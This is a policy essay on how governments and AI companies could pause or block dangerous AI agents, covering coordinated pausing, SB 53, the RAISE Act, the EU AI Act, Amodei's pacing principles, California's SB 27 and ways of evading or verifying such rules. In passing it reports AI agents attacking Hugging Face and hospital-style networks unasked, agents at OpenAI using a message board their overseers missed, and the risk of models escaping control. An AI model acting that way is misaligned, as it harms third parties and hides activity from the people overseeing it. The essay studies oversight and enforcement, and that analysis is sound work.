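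A company's claim that dropping its own safeguards makes no difference can be true for every company and still lead them all to a bad result. Suppose five companies have models that are equally good at helping criminals attack hospitals. If all five use strong safeguards, the chance of a major attack in a given year is 1%. If at least one does not, the chance is 10%, because criminals will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. Once the other four have dropped their safeguards, a company adds no risk by dropping its own. This is true for each of the five, even though together they have raised the risk by nine percentage points.

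The companies are all watching one another, so what one does can affect what the others do. In this example, a company that keeps its safeguards does not directly help the hospitals, but it may make it easier for the other companies to restore theirs. If it drops its safeguards, it gives every other company one more reason not to restore theirs.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new release raises the yearly risk by 0.3 percentage points, every developer can plausibly call its own contribution minor, even though ten releases together raise the risk by three points.

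This reasoning excuses a company only when someone could do the same harm with another company's system, as a criminal who needs any capable model could, and not when the company's own agent causes harm without being asked. Suppose each of the five companies' agents has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company withholds its agent. Hugging Face would have been no better off in July if several other companies had also had agents equally able to break in.

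Anthropic's policy makes it harder to use the marginal risk argument casually. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer need approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission.

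Anthropic has also said it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. This is the most useful of its requirements, because it lets governments learn about a danger that no company can remove alone. But five companies could each publish a candid report of this kind and still go ahead with their models.

### Pausing together

If no company wants to stop alone, several could agree to stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to do this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and tells the other developers, who pause related work of their own. The developers then analyse the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only once they meet set safety thresholds.

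The scheme would reduce the pressure that Karnofsky describes. Under a rule that binds only one company, that company falls behind its rivals if it honestly reports a danger. If the report also stops its rivals, the company loses much less by making it. But a company that is already behind would welcome a pause and might exaggerate a danger to bring one about, while the leader would still have a reason to hide a danger, so somebody independent would have to check the tests.

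Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
- Developers formally agree to pause under stated conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree that all of them will pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find a dangerous capability.

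In an assurance game, the shared auditor could be enough, because it gives each company good evidence of what the others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the evidence would show a company that a rival had broken the pause but would not prevent it, so the agreement would also need penalties, such as a large deposit that a company forfeits if it breaks the pause.

A voluntary agreement binds only its members. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both Chinese, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. If the members are six months ahead of everyone else, they can pause for a few months without being overtaken. A longer pause would gradually let developers who have promised less take the lead.

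Alaga and Schuett single out competition law as a major obstacle. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The court rejected the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

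Such agreements deserve suspicion. In 1969 the American government accused the country's largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled the case that year. AI developers could similarly call a pause a safety measure while using it to keep earning money from older models, and their customers could not tell whether the pause was really for safety.

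Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies can warn one another about a dangerous capability without agreeing on what to do about it. Each can also publish its own promise to pause after such a warning, although matching promises could look like a secret agreement if the companies worked them out together. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan.

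A company's lawyers may still advise against a pause even if the company would probably win in court, because a lawsuit could take years. Legislators could remove most of the legal doubt by exempting pauses that an independent auditor has called for. The exemption should cover only work related to the danger, expire after a fixed period unless the auditor renews it, and leave agreements on prices illegal.

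## Whether governments could enforce the rule

A pause that companies agree among themselves binds only the companies that join. A law could bind every developer within a government's reach, but writing a good threshold into it is not enough. To enforce the rule, a government needs:

- knowledge that a model exists;
- access to the model to test it;
- the power to stop the developer from using it, as well as from selling it;
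- a penalty that costs more than breaking the rule would gain; and
- reach over developers and users outside its territory.

A gap in one of these can make the others useless. If the government doesn't know that the company has built the network-probing agent, its testers have nothing to examine. If the government can test the agent but can't stop the company from using it, it can only publish a warning.

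### What existing law allows

Three laws regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

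| What enforcement needs | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Public reports on new models, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Similar reports, and registration with a new state office | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold |
| Access for testing | None | None | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
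| Power to block a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Reach | Large developers active in the state | Large developers active in the state | Any company that puts a model on the European market |

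New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Governor Newsom had earlier vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a similar ban.

State officials can still use older laws. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is monitoring compliance with SB 53 and has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face. Such a lawsuit can make a company more careful next time, but Bonta filed this one months after the attack.

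Of the three laws, only the AI Act lets an authority block a release, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before launching a model. The Commission can order safety measures if an evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole Union, and it can restrict or withdraw the model. These powers apply only to the European market, so a developer that uses an agent only in its own American offices may have no obligations to the Commission.

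The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to a capability-threshold rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define levels of risk for each major danger, report to the Commission's AI Office on each new model, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. The companies define the risk levels themselves, so the code gives legal weight to frameworks much like the ones they already had.

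A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so it would earn back a Californian fine of $1 million in under 15 minutes. The largest European fine would be about $1.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Suppose the company would gain $500 million by releasing an agent three months early, and has a 50% chance of getting caught. A fine would deter it only if it exceeded $1 billion, so the European fine would barely be enough and the Californian one would be far too small.

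### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger American law in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

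*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes principles that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block both sales and internal use through a set administrative process. These principles would give the American government the knowledge, access and blocking power that the state laws lack.

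The speed limit is a waiting period. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait starts at something like a capability threshold but ends on a set date. If testers found a serious fault on day 59 of a 60-day wait, the company could still start using the model this way on day 61 unless the agency stepped in.

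Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only 126 days. The delay is short because a company continues its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

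These estimates agree partly because both come from the same forecasting model, built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. He warns that they are highly uncertain. But both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied throughout. Anthropic also postponed a large training run by six weeks while continuing its research, which amounts to a delay of only two or three days in Lifland's model. The wait is still useful practice because the company will learn which of its work counts as using a model to improve the next one.

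### Who has to go to court

Amodei's principles contrast sharply with a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's test for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.

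Requiring harm to be "imminent" would defeat most capability thresholds. In the hospital example, the threshold was meant to keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 5%. A company's lawyers could argue that an attack with a 10% chance of happening in the next year is not imminent, and they would probably win. The agent would then stay on sale until somebody could show that an attack was close, and by then a court order might come too late.

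Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports further objections. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would set licensing requirements for evaluators.

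The case for a demanding court test is reasonable. Early in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. That experience gives the company good reason to want a judge between it and the government. But a judge could prevent abuse under a test that left out the word "imminent", and without ignoring the department's experts.

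Anthropic has since backed away from parts of the draft, promising to rewrite the wording that would override state laws. Amodei then wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In December, he said that he had not read the leaked text and that his staff had gone beyond their task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). His November principles are much closer to what the critics wanted, but they would have to be written into a bill before Congress could pass them.

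*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Senate negotiators are considering, under which the government could block a model it judged unsafe and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

The order matters because lawsuits are slow. During a three-month case, the Senate's approach could keep a harmless agent off the market, while Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous one on sale. For an open-weight model, a block that comes after release would do almost nothing, because people will have downloaded the weights on the first day. A fair compromise would let the government block a model for 30 days, then require it to convince a judge to extend the block.

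Other federal bills deal with emergencies or with more distant dangers. A bill announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown would help if an agent on a company's servers began attacking hospitals, but only after the harm had started. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI.

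### California's SB 27

California may act before Congress. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which legislators will consider in 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main limits the bill would impose, both starting on 1 April 2027.

- **A cap on research computing.** A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
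- **A delay on using new models for research.** For a set period after the developer last changed a model's weights, it could train and test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate AI research.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank. Both limits would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. From July 2027, the state's emergency services office could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. An ordinary California law takes effect the following January, so a start in April would require an urgency law, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

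SB 27's limits apply whatever an agent's tests reveal, so it is not a capability-threshold rule. Lifland thinks such limits are currently more promising than Amodei's preferred approach of blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The main reason to prefer a cap on computing power is that an auditor can measure it, whereas experts may honestly disagree about whether an agent's safeguards are good enough. But a cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and it would let a developer keep selling access to a finished agent that can take over a hospital's network. A legislature could adopt both kinds of rule, since they serve different purposes.

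Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms carry more weight than their praise. They mainly worry that companies could do their research with models trained on fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which the delay doesn't cover. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough that a new model below that line could outperform the larger models old enough to be allowed after a delay of several months. Developers could also let start-ups do research with their newest models, then hire the start-ups or buy the results.

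Enforcement would be weak at first. Independent checks on how companies report their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit the figures itself before then. Fines could be serious, at up to $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation and per day. But the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

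Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes a companion bill, AB 1, as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. Bonta's office co-sponsors AB 1 and SB 27, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have spoken in favour of them. The wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

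### Ways round the rule

A company could break the rule most easily by using an agent internally without telling anyone. SB 53 requires reports on the risks of internal use, but the state can't check what a company leaves out. A rule that applies only at release therefore gives companies a reason to keep internal use secret. The rule needs to apply when a company first uses a model for its own work, as it would under Amodei's principles and SB 27.

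A rival can also copy a capability by distillation, which means training its own model on a leading model's answers to a great many questions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, so a leading developer that releases an agent safely can still help a rival release a dangerous one.

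Withholding a model makes it harder to copy, because rivals cannot query a model that is not on sale. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow Chinese companies too, by leaving them with weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. But the limits would leave worse algorithms to steal only if they slowed development, since a company that finishes a powerful agent and keeps it off the market still has advanced algorithms that could be stolen.

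Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can switch off every copy. A government could ban their publication, order websites to remove the files and forbid companies to use them. Businesses with lawyers would mostly obey, but a criminal gang would keep its copy. The rule can therefore work only if the government enforces it before publication, on a developer it has power over.

A government may be unable to enforce the rule against a foreign developer. The EU can fine a Chinese company that sells in Europe, but it has little power over one that posts its weights on a Chinese website and has no European business. The American government can restrict exports of the advanced chips that such a company needs. Amodei wants it to keep restricting them while it seeks an agreement with China on AI safety.

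The further behind foreign developers are, the less they weaken the rule. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which include Meta's as well as Chinese ones, trailed by about three months. Both estimates predate Mythos and Astra, and the gap in hacking may differ from the gap on a general index. They also compare released models, so the American lead could be longer if developers have stronger unreleased ones.

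Software companies can repair the worst flaws in a few months, but nobody can work out how to control superintelligent systems in that time. Lifland thinks solving this problem would take many years of slower development. He therefore wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, as a signal to China, and then try hard to negotiate limits that cover both countries. Amodei seems to think domestic measures can make the risk very small.

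In its first public response to the calls for a slowdown, China dismissed them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. But Amodei had combined his call with a warning that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, so Beijing may have been rejecting the warning more than the idea of limits. The United States and China have since taken a small step together. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation.

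President Trump also rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up. His opposition may be a bigger obstacle than China's response, at least for the federal proposals, because a law that lets the government block a model has little effect if the president does not want to use that power.

### How outsiders could check

A government that wants to stop secret use of an agent needs people or records inside the company. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They can check whether the company follows its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. AB 1 would go further by making embedded evaluators a legal requirement in California.

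An on-site evaluator can notice things that no report would mention, such as engineers using a model that has not passed its tests. But evaluators can miss what the company's own leaders have missed, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used. To discover it, a handful of outsiders would have had to find the one team that had seen activity there and ask it the right question.

Evaluators also need independence. METR's recent reports on OpenAI and Anthropic were valuable, but the companies could remove confidential material from them. A law could let evaluators send the full version to a regulator and protect them from dismissal. It could also have the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund that the companies finance.

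Whistleblowers cost governments less than inspectors do and may know more. SB 53 forbids large developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, but it protects only those whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. Other employees have to rely on more general laws. Employees may also stay quiet for fear of losing money. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

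Automating research may make whistleblowers rarer, because fewer people would know about a forbidden project, even as such projects become more dangerous. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 5% chance a year of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 92%. If agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 23%.

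Regulators can also track how computing power is used. Large data centres are hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a small city and a few companies make most of their chips. An auditor could compare a company's chips and electricity bills with the work it reports.

Lifland and colleagues suggest rules that would make such accounts easier to check. A company might have to spend 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for secret work on new capabilities. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so the auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research.

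The accounts can still mislead. Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips, and each new chip performs three times as many operations as an old one. If the company does its research on all the old chips, it can report that research takes 25% of its operations, although research uses half of its chips. That would be a fair measure if the old chips were three times slower at the work, but some tasks depend more on memory than on speed. SB 27 would count operations and let each company choose how to measure them, which encourages this kind of manoeuvre.

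Tracking computing power also works better for finding large training runs than for finding dangerous uses. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest mock network for a median cost of $168, and an attack that cheap would not show up in an electricity bill. To enforce a capability-threshold rule, a government would need to track computing power to discover that a powerful model exists. It would also need evaluators to see what the company does with the model, and whistleblowers to report what the evaluators miss.

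### Whether imperfect enforcement is worth having

Supporters of the rule reply that a law can do good even if some developers escape it, for instance by delaying criminals' access to capable agents. Suppose a foreign company will publish an equally capable agent in seven months. A rule that keeps American agents away from criminals until then gives hospitals up to seven months to prepare. If one American company breaks the rule after two months, hospitals have only two months.

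A law can do more against agents that cause harm without being asked. In the earlier example of five companies, if four withheld their agents and the fifth ignored the rule, the yearly chance of a disaster would still fall from 9.6% to 2%.

Imperfect enforcement also does harm. Careless companies gain customers by breaking a law that careful ones obey, and a government may become less watchful because it believes the law is working. The hospitals also have to use the seven months for repairs, so a law does more good if it pays for the work at hospitals that cannot afford it.

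### Who would hold the power

An official who can block a $10 billion product has great power over the company that makes it. A government could threaten to block a model unless its developer dropped a lawsuit, changed how the model answers political questions or gave the military unrestricted access. It could also approve a friendly company's agent and delay its rival's. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the long-term scheme they prefer, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would set a limit. Because such estimates are subjective, they think the scheme would work less well under a malicious or incompetent government than simple limits on computing power.

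Withholding the best agents from the public can concentrate power even if officials are honest. The companies that built the agents can still use them, and perhaps the government's intelligence agencies can too. A few hundred people might then have tools that no newspaper, opposition party or small business could match. A rule that restricted sales but not internal or government use would make this worse.

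Leaving decisions to the companies does not remove the problem, because their executives already decide who may use the most powerful agents, and voters cannot replace them. Lifland accepts that letting governments block models would have "many huge problems", but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. This seems right for the most dangerous agents, if the law limits what officials can do.

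A precise capability threshold is one way to limit officials' abuse of the rule. If the law specifies the test, the attacker to be assumed and the evidence that ends a block, an official who wants to punish a company has to produce a test result, which the company can challenge in court. If the law lets officials block any "unacceptable" risk, they need only an opinion. The legislature could also have one body test the agents and another decide whether to block them, make every block expire unless a judge renews it, and apply the same release condition to the government's own agencies.
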